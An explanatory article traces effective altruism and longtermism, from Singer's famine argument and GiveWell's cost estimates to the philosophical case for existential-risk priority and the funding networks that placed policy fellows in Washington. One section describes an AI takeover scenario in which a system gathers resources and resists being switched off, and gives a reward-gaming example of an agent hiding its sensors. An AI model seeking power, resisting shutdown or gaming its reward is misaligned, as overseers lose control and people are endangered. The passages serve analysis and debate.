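# Effective altruism, longtermism and their influence on AI governance

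## What are effective altruism and longtermism?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermism developed within EA, and the two terms now appear together in debates over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), but they have different meanings. Many effective altruists work on malaria or the treatment of farm animals, and a person can support strict rules for AI without belonging to the movement or considering the far future.

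### From famine relief to a ranking of causes

Effective altruists usually trace their ideas to *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), an essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer wrote about nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, whom poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left destitute. He proposed that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer argued that the duty is the same whether the person in need is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, and even if other people could help but do not. He concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to spend the money on clothes we do not need instead. He also defended a more demanding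 version of the principle, under which people should keep giving until they would lose something of comparable moral importance.

This argument implies that people in rich countries should give, but it doesn't show which charities make the best use of the money. Eight friends working in finance faced that question when they tried to choose charities in their spare time. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, charities published little about whether their work succeeded, and the private foundations that the friends approached refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the group, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and founded GiveWell, which estimates how many lives a charity saves or improves per dollar. GiveWell has since directed more than $2.6 billion. It expects the $1.4 billion of this that went to its current top charities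 to save over 340,000 lives, or roughly one for every $4,100. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, estimates about $5,500 a life for programmes such as insecticide-treated bednets, compared with the $1 million or more that governments of rich countries will typically spend to save one person. All of these estimates come from people inside the movement, but the gap is so wide that such programmes would still be cheaper even if the figures were badly wrong.

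Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, added a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. Their organisation, Giving What We Can, opened in November 2009 and had 64 members within a year. The movement got its name a little later, from the team that founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, an umbrella charity, in 2011. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reports that 11,189 people have now made the pledge, though Singer's principle would require far more of most of them.

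MacAskill regards the basic idea as uncontroversial and thinks the real disagreements are about which causes, charities and careers follow from it. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, the political theorist Yascha Mounk challenged this by saying that a person who gives to her church or her home town may have no general aim of improving the world, so telling her that malaria nets do more good for the same money doesn't address her reason for giving. MacAskill granted that people give for many reasons, such as repaying a school that helped them. He replied that many also want to make the world better, and that anyone comfortably off in a rich country should have that as one of their motives.

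For people who do have that motive, effective altruists have developed a way of ranking problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets it out in its most exact form. (80,000 Hours gives career advice; it credits the framework to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which began inside GiveWell and went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025.) The framework has three factors:

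- *Scale*: how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
- *Tractability*, or solvability: what fraction of the problem people would solve if they doubled the resources now going to it.
- *Neglectedness*: how few resources go to it already.

Multiplying the factors together gives the good that one extra dollar does. Suppose that solving some disease would add a million years of healthy life, that doubling the effort against it would solve 1% of the problem, and that donors now spend $10 million a year on it. Another $10 million would then buy 10,000 healthy years, at $1,000 each. If donors were already spending $1 billion a year, doubling the effort would take another $1 billion, and each healthy year would cost $100,000. This is why effective altruists often choose unfashionable causes. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion a year is spent on global health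 and under $100 million on fighting factory farming.

80,000 Hours admits that the method has weaknesses. An analyst can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly ("malaria" will score higher than "global health"), and tractability is mostly guesswork where no one has tried a solution yet. A larger difficulty is that analysts must still decide whose good counts. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, so it measures scale by significance for future generations. It scores a 1% reduction in the risk of human extinction as equal in value to ending extreme poverty and ten times as valuable as curing cancer. It calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and sensitive to value judgements. A donor who gave less weight to future people could use the same three factors and choose to fund bednets.

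In practice, the movement works on three broad causes, which *Frequent questions & honest objections* lists as global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

### Longtermism, existential risk and expected value

Singer held that distance in space makes no moral difference. Longtermists say much the same about distance in time, and they add that far more people may live in the future than have lived so far. In the ordinary version of the view, improving the long-term future is one key priority among others. *Strong longtermism* is the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Someone who accepts the ordinary version can still think that a government should spend most of its effort on people alive today, but a strong longtermist would find that position much harder to defend.

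An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea into this debate and argued that an action's long-run value depends mainly on whether it raises or lowers such risk. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered.

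Nobody can run a controlled trial on preventing a nuclear war, so people who work on such risks reason about *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can pay for a clinic that is certain to save 100 lives, or for a vaccine project that has a 1% chance of saving 20,000 lives and otherwise saves none. The clinic's expected value is 100 lives, and the project's is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 lives. A donor who goes by expected value will choose the vaccine project, even though it will very probably save no one. 80,000 Hours scores problems in this way, treating a 10% chance of solving all of a problem like a certain 10% reduction, though it concedes that people who dislike risk need not value the two equally.

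### AI safety, AI ethics and AI governance

*AI safety* is research and advocacy aimed at preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI systems, especially very capable ones. Much of it concerns the alignment problem, which is how to ensure that systems at least as capable as people further human values. *Effective altruism in depth* compares humans in the worst outcome to chimpanzees, who have little control over their own future because humans have so much. It also warns that power could become extremely concentrated in a small elite, even if the systems did exactly what their owners wanted.

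*AI ethics* is research and advocacy that starts from present harms, fairness and accountability. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and labour abuse. If a company uses AI to sort job applications, a researcher in AI ethics will ask whether the system turns down qualified women, and whether rejected applicants can learn the reason and appeal. A researcher in AI safety is more likely to ask what happens when the company lets a much more capable system run its computers unsupervised, and whether anyone could stop it. The two fields overlap in cases such as fraud committed with AI, which is both a present harm and a form of misuse.

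*AI governance* means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how AI is built and used. People who work on it are concerned with who writes the rules, who checks that developers obey them, and whether the rules can keep up with the technology. AI governance includes both audits for discrimination and limits on training dangerous models. Advocates of safety and advocates of ethics therefore seek the attention of the same legislators, which is one reason they quarrel.

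### Four groups that public debate merges

Effective altruists ask how to do the most good, and they reach different answers. The movement has no central authority or membership requirements, and some effective altruists work only on current problems.

Longtermists share a view about the moral importance of the future. Many of the best-known longtermists are effective altruists, but a person could also come to the view through worry about nuclear waste or the climate, without any contact with effective altruists.

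Other people fear AI because of the danger to people alive today. If someone believes that AI systems could escape human control within ten or twenty years, the eight billion people now alive are reason enough to act, even without considering future generations. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Whatever Coxon's other views, people can share that fear without accepting longtermism.

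The online rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already warning in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. In an October 2026 explainer, AFP describes the community as a neighbour of effective altruism, with many of the same members and ideas. Both communities reason with explicit probabilities and regard preventing extinction as a top priority. But rationalism did not begin with charity, and Yudkowsky's warning does not depend on Singer's argument about the duty to give.

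One person may belong to all four groups, which is why the labels are easily confused. The differences between them still matter for any claim about influence. For example, an official who supports a safety rule out of fear for people alive today would have no reason to drop it if longtermism were refuted.

### What effective altruists put first

Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey of effective altruists, in which about 1,850 people rated each cause on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. About 35% rated AI risks a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty, 21% for animal welfare and 15% for biosecurity. About 70% gave AI risks one of the two highest ratings, and about the same share did so for global health and poverty. Respondents could give several causes the highest rating,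 so the survey does not show how many people place AI above everything else.

When the survey asked how the movement should divide its resources, respondents on average gave about 37% to near-term causes that help people, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. Global health and poverty was the clear top priority in 2015, but many members have since changed their minds. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Most of these had moved away from global poverty, and most had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

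Strong longtermism divides the movement. The 2024 survey asked respondents how far they agreed with a statement close to its definition, that for anyone trying to do good, nothing matters more than how our actions affect the very distant future. The average answer was near neutral, with one cluster agreeing and another disagreeing. Those who agreed tended to some extent to rate AI risks higher. The figures on dividing resources are weaker evidence of a link, because the survey's longtermist category expressly included global catastrophic risks. Someone who worried about AI only because of the danger to people alive today would also have had good reason to put resources there.

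Singer, now 80, objects to the Trump administration's treatment of effective altruism as a campaign to slow AI down. In December 2026 he told the Associated Press that AI safety is "one element of effective altruism and, in my view, it's not the majority element". Singer has an interest in saying so because his own causes are poverty and animal suffering, but the survey supports him on the number of people. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, supports him on funding. Robinson said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI, though he added that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. A cause without a majority can still have the most committed supporters, and their commitment may influence governments more than the average member's views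 do.

Critics and defenders of the movement disagree about whether longtermism shaped AI policy or governments would have adopted much the same measures for other reasons. They also disagree about whether its influence, if any, made policy worse.

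## How does concern for future people lead to AI policy?

The longtermist case for AI policy starts from a moral claim about people who do not yet exist and ends with advice for governments. It has five steps:

1. Future people count as much as people alive today.
2. There may be very many of them.
3. People today can predictably make their prospects better or worse.
4. The development of advanced AI is one of the largest opportunities to do so.
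5. Governments and donors should therefore give AI policy exceptional priority.

Someone can accept the moral claim and still reject the conclusion, most obviously by doubting that anyone can foresee what will help people a million years from now.

### How philosophers came to put extinction first

The best-known starting point is a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. His reason was that survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years, whereas civilisation has so far lasted only a few thousand.

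*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates that if each star in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should care far more about safety than about developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of the resources that extinction would. If a civilisation could use those resources for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

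*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) showed that the argument works without space travel. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ (10 quadrillion) future lives. If a project lowered the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, the expected gain would be 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives. The project would almost certainly make no difference, but on this reasoning it would be worth as much as saving 100 million people for sure.

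Nick Beckstead reached a similar conclusion from broader assumptions in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory, which includes both whether people survive and how well they live.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) focused more on where the danger comes from. Ord surveyed the possible causes of existential catastrophe and judged that the risks people create, above all AI, are far larger than the natural ones. He put the remaining chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million. Astronomers can base a figure like that on orbits and past impacts, but for AI Ord had to rely on his own judgement.

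### Who counts, and how many there might be

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the most rigorous version of the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They give a life the same weight whenever it occurs, and admit their case would fail if later lives counted even modestly less. At a discount of 1% a year, one life today would outweigh about 20,000 lives a thousand years from now. Greaves and MacAskill say almost all moral philosophers reject such a discount. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed that the discount rate should be zero.

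Counting everyone equally does not settle whether it is bad that people never come into existence. On a *person-affecting* view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but people who were never born would lose nothing, so the enormous number of possible future people would not make it worse. Bostrom estimated that on this view sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He thought this would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease.

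For those who do count the loss of future lives, the next step is to estimate how many there could be. A typical species lasts about a million years, according to Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, though horseshoe crabs have survived for hundreds of millions. Greaves and MacAskill multiply the length of time civilisation might last by the number of lives each century could hold, and they use three totals:

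- The *restricted* estimate is 10¹⁴ lives. It assumes that humans stay on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century.
- The *low* estimate is 10¹⁸, which is what a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System would contribute.
- The *main* estimate is 10²⁴. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate must be at least this high, because people might settle other stars or build conscious software.

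These are averages over possible futures, so the largest future that someone takes seriously will dominate the average. For example, a 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill offer the smaller estimates because they understand why readers might distrust a case driven by such speculative scenarios.

### How anyone could affect the far future

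Most actions have effects that fade, or that nobody can predict after a few decades. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions but argue that there are exceptions, which depend on *persistent states*, conditions of the world that will probably last for an extremely long time once they begin. If the world may soon settle into either a good persistent state or a bad one, shifting the odds now has lasting effects. Extinction is the clearest example of such a state, since humans are very unlikely to evolve a second time.

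Another might be a world run by artificial superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost every kind of mental work. In a *takeover* scenario, an AI system improves itself until it is far more capable than people. It gathers resources and resists being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal, and eventually it kills humans or permanently suppresses them. In an *entrenchment* scenario, an authoritarian government builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police stop rebellions before they start, and an AI army replaces the soldiers who could stage a coup. Before he dies, the ruler hands power to an AI system that shares his goals. Software can copy itself and does not age, so the regime might last as long as civilisation does.

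The takeover scenario assumes that AI systems would want power badly enough to push humanity aside. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that nobody has established this. He grants that power is useful for many goals. But money is useful for many of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In the same way, an AI system might find power useful but be unwilling to disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad accepts that developers sometimes give systems the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he argues that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that modern language models understand moral instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone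 tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused.

Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power does not by itself show that AI systems would seize it. His exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question reveals little about how a more capable system would act during a long task with real tools. His objection also applies much less to the entrenchment scenario, in which a human ruler is the one who wants power.

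### What a billion dollars might buy

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on AI safety with spending on bednets, which they say saves one life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is, so they use assumptions they consider cautious. Experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1% to 10%. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce that risk by 1%, to 0.099%.

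Multiplying the two gives 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, so $1 billion lowers existential risk by 1 in 100,000. Each $100 is one ten-millionth of that sum, so it lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion, or 10⁻¹². On the main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, that reduction is worth 10¹² lives. The table gives the results for all three estimates, along with their figures for pandemic preparedness and for finding the remaining large asteroids.

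| Estimate of future lives | AI safety, lives per $100 | Pandemic preparedness, lives per $100 | Asteroid detection, lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (10²⁴) | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| Low (10¹⁸) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| Restricted (10¹⁴) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

On the restricted estimate, bednets come out far ahead of asteroid detection and slightly ahead of pandemic preparedness. Only AI safety still beats bednets, by 4,000 to one. But its figures have the least evidence behind them, so anyone who rejects the speculative population estimates still has to base the argument on speculative estimates about AI.

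Greaves and MacAskill themselves show how the comparison could fail. If only 10¹⁴ people will ever live, the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance, then AI safety spending would save 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets. They find this combination of assumptions unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree. Critics also object to basing policy on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

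The estimate also depends on how neglected the field is. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on these issues, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. They are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

### Lasting change short of extinction

*Value lock-in* means that one set of values gains control of the world and nobody can dislodge it for an extremely long time. It can happen through a *concentration of power*, in which a person or small group controls so much that no one else can check them. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists lock-in separately from extinction and global catastrophe as a way AI could affect the far future. It also lists lasting improvements, such as the end of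 all disease.

This route to the longtermist conclusion avoids much of the dispute about unborn people. Suppose a trillion people will live under a single world government whatever we do now. Making that government humane rather than brutal would improve the future without changing how many people live in it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think work on AI is valuable on most views about population, and even on the view that humanity's future will contain more bad than good. The argument still fails on some strict person-affecting theories, on which the two futures cannot be compared because different people would be born under each government.

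MacAskill has moved towards this second route. He told 80,000 Hours that he had come to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. In August 2025 Forethought, the research organisation where he works, published his series of essays on what to do about the future beyond avoiding disaster. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates *surviving*, which means avoiding near-term catastrophe, from *flourishing*, which means making the future better if we do survive. He expects that a surviving civilisation would probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could, as he explains in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*

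Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of survival and that survivors can expect a future 20% as good as the best possible one. If the best possible future has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 0.20, while doubling the quality of the survivors' future would raise it to 0.36. In this example, flourishing has more room for improvement than survival, though it might also be much harder to achieve.

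In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* criticised Bostrom's *Maxipok* principle, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe. They argue that this makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and they think many lie in between. In Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, they say that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people can influence whether this happens and what becomes locked in. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026), by a Forethought employee who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, notes another Forethought report's argument that coups carried out with AI are a realistic possibility.

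Other longtermists have doubts about this change of direction. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that hardly anyone has written down the reasons for it. Its author thinks it is extremely hard to do anything now that will predictably affect the world trillions of years from now, and sees extinction as the clear exception. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested that most of the lock-ins worth worrying about would reduce the future's value by more than 90%, which would make them existential catastrophes anyway.

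The commenter's point shows that the disagreement is partly about words, since Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential. The disagreement is real when the loss is large but not drastic. Suppose two powers divide the universe equally and only one does anything good with its half. Half the possible value is lost, but someone who follows Maxipok might not count this as a failure.

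### From the argument to policy

Concern for future people most directly supports policies that favor caution over speed. Bostrom estimates that a ten-year delay in developing advanced technology is worth accepting if it lowers existential risk by as little as a millionth of a percentage point. A person-affecting utilitarian would favor moving faster. Bostrom argues that, on this view, if some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, the risk that they die of old age first is a serious reason not to delay.

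Longtermists also tend to favour international coordination. A government or company that fears losing a race has a reason to cut short its safety tests, and a treaty could weaken that reason. Greaves and MacAskill single out cooperation between countries and between companies as an aim of policy work. Clarke and Whittlestone add that AI could make conflict more dangerous. For instance, an automated system might wrongly warn that an attack is imminent, or countries might fight over data centres and chip factories. They think AI could also help countries cooperate, through better translation or new ways of making binding commitments.

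The focus on superintelligence gives longtermists a reason to regulate the most capable models early and more strictly than ordinary software. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a *pacing problem*, in which technology changes faster than governments can respond. Developers know more about their systems than officials do, technology companies can pay higher salaries, and industry groups lobby against change. Governments often learn from accidents, but nobody could correct a rule after extinction or under an unbreakable dictatorship. Tests before release and duties to report dangerous capabilities fit this reasoning.

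Concern about lock-in adds a different aim: stopping any person or government from using AI to escape all checks on its power. MacAskill also warns against locking in today's idea of a perfect society, because that would make its mistakes permanent too. This favours policies that leave later generations free to change course.

People who count only those alive today may support many of the same measures. Even for a longtermist, the philosophical argument covers less than it may seem to. Greaves and MacAskill mainly discuss how to spend money or choose a career. Their proof compares far-future benefits that people can obtain "without net near-future harm", so a regulation that delayed a useful medicine would need a separate defence. Greaves and Tarsney note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether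 a more expansive form is plausible. An official could accept the minimal form and still have no longtermist view on most AI legislation.

### Why longtermists disagree about pausing, racing and open models

Longtermists who agree about the value of the future can still want opposite policies, because they disagree about which policies reduce the risk. If a pause in training more powerful models would give safety researchers time to catch up, the loss from the delay would be trivial by Bostrom's arithmetic. But if only the most careful developers paused, the least careful might build superintelligence first, and the same arithmetic would then be a strong argument against the pause.

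Racing to build advanced AI raises a similar problem. A longtermist who mainly fears that an authoritarian state will build it first may want democracies to move quickly. Another may think that any race makes an AI takeover more likely, whoever wins. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of permanent dictatorship by two percentage points and raises the chance of an AI takeover by three. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is a mistake. It would be the right choice if the numbers were reversed, and nobody has measured either one. MacAskill has argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. This proposal addresses both fears but depends on the members cooperating.

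Open models divide longtermists along similar lines. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model. This makes it harder for one company or government to monopolise AI and lets outside researchers look for dangerous flaws. But the company cannot take the model back if, say, it turns out to help people with little expertise make a dangerous pathogen. Longtermists who worry most about engineered pandemics will therefore usually want companies to keep the weights of their most capable models private, while those who worry most about dictatorship have a reason to want them published.

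## How did the idea reach governments?

In the early 2000s, the risk that AI might destroy humanity was a subject for a few philosophers and internet forums. By the autumn of 2023, fellows whose salaries came from a funder close to effective altruism were working for several of the US senators drafting AI laws. People in and around the movement gained this influence by funding organisations, steering graduates into policy jobs, preparing research that officials could use, and supplying terms such as "existential risk" that politicians and journalists adopted.

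### Institutes and research agendas

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It gave a small group of philosophers and scientists time to study existential risk when few other academics took the subject seriously, and Ord wrote *The Precipice* while he worked there. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the engineer Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Rees sits in the House of Lords, so he could raise the subject with British politicians directly. In 2014 Tallinn joined the physicist Max Tegmark and others in founding the Future of Life Institute in the United States. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on making AI safe, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million in August 2015, according to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Future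 of Life Institute*.

Officials can do little with papers on the value of the far future. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who ran a programme on AI governance inside FHI, tried to offer something more usable in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). He asked what AI systems will be able to do and how soon, how governments and companies will compete over them, and what institutions people should want if they could agree to build some. A defence or trade ministry might ask the same questions. Dafoe's programme left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which also trains young researchers. FHI closed in April 2024 after a long dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had stopped the institute from hiring or raising money since 2020.

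In London, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience took the same concerns to the British government. Ord co-wrote its report *Future Proof* (2021), which asked ministers to make ordinary administrative improvements, such as appointing a chief risk officer and bringing more AI expertise into the civil service.

The largest investment in policy research went to Washington. In 2019 Jason Matheny, a former US intelligence official who had also worked at FHI, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch and another $42 million in 2021, according to Bordelon's 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. CSET's researchers wrote about semiconductors, skilled workers and Chinese industry, mostly in the language of national security. Matheny then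 joined the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security, and in 2022 became head of the RAND Corporation, an old and influential think tank.

A funder can use a research agenda to decide which questions already have worked-out answers when politicians suddenly want advice. Coefficient Giving still does this openly. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered money for work on policy, law, international coordination and strategy that would reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It did not offer money for research on biased hiring software.

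A funder can choose the questions without controlling the answers. A CSET spokesperson told Bordelon that the centre has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasise the harms AI already does. Any think tank would claim such discretion, but the claim about the researchers is easier to check because CSET publishes its work. Officials can also ignore a good paper, and usually do until an event makes them need one, as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT did in November 2022.

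### Grants then and now

Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that they chose to build Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, with GiveWell instead of hiring staff for their own foundation, Good Ventures. The table lists some of Open Philanthropy's grants to organisations that deal with AI policy or advise governments, plus one to an AI company. The 2025 figure is from Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

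| Date | Recipient | Sum | What the grant was for, or what the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million | Reducing risks from AI |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | AI safety work |
| Before 2019 launch | CSET | $55 million | Think tank on security and technology |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | The same |
| 2022 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million | First group of policy fellows |
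| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Research and advocacy on catastrophic risk |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years | Think tank on AI policy and standards |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI systems by October 2023, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the programme that funds this work reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than the total Matsakis gave for all the years up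 to October 2023.

The two sets of figures may not count the same things. The newer ones cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), but it is unclear whether they include grants for policy work. The largest grants mostly pay for technical research. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will work on alignment, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that cannot be trusted. So although spending has risen sixfold since 2024, pressure on governments may not have risen as much. But Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and it plans to keep expanding.

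The organisation's priorities have changed as it has grown. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it gave away over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, so AI received about a third. If the forecast for 2026 is right, AI will receive as much that year as all causes combined, including AI, received in 2025. Robinson's claim that global health has received more of the movement's money was about past years and may soon need revising. Berger adds that donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million in 2025, which still leaves one couple as the source of roughly four-fifths of the money.

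Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a second very large donor for most of 2022. He launched the FTX Future Fund that February, with Beckstead in charge, and within months it had committed well over $100 million to longtermist projects. Some of the recipients had no connection to the movement. The information scholar Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the fund paid for some computer science professors to take time off from teaching, and that they regarded it as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund closed.

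Other donors backed some of the groups that appeared in Washington in 2023. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, told Matsakis that he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which commissions opinion polls on AI, started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had once helped lead an effort to start effective altruism groups at every college, but by then he was trying to distance himself from the movement.

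Grants can create organisations that would not otherwise exist and sustain them for years before anyone asks for their advice, but they do not give the donor lasting control. OpenAI accepted $30 million in 2017 to support safety work, and by 2023 it was a leading competitor in the commercial AI race that many longtermists fear.

### Careers in government

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011, is named after the number of hours in a typical career. At first it was best known for suggesting that some graduates take highly paid jobs and donate much of their pay. It later put more emphasis on working directly on neglected problems. In 2017 it published a guide to careers in AI policy by Miles Brundage, an FHI researcher who later led policy research at OpenAI. Coefficient Giving still sends readers to the 80,000 Hours job board.

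Career advice had a large effect in Washington partly because Congress employs so few people who understand AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service started in 2022 to supply them. It trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks (Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*). Most of the early fellows had a background in AI or biotechnology. Horizon pays their salaries, as a 1970 federal law allows non-profit organisations to do, so a senator's office gets an expert at no cost.

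Many of these temporary jobs become permanent. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donors to support the programme, states that every fellow who had finished it stayed in policy or public service. The funder's money therefore influences who works in government for much longer than two years.

A fellow can brief a senator, suggest witnesses for a hearing or draft part of a bill, so it matters a good deal whether fellows arrive with a shared agenda. But only the senator can introduce the bill or vote for it, and a fellow who pushes a cause too hard is likely to lose the senator's trust.

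### What Politico reported in October 2023

Bordelon published his investigation on 13 October 2023, when the Senate was holding private meetings with technology executives and researchers, called AI Insight Forums, to prepare legislation. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows. Current and former fellows worked in these places:

- the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who were working on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer (Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity);
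- the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI;
- the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee;
- the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State;
- think tanks including RAND and CSET.

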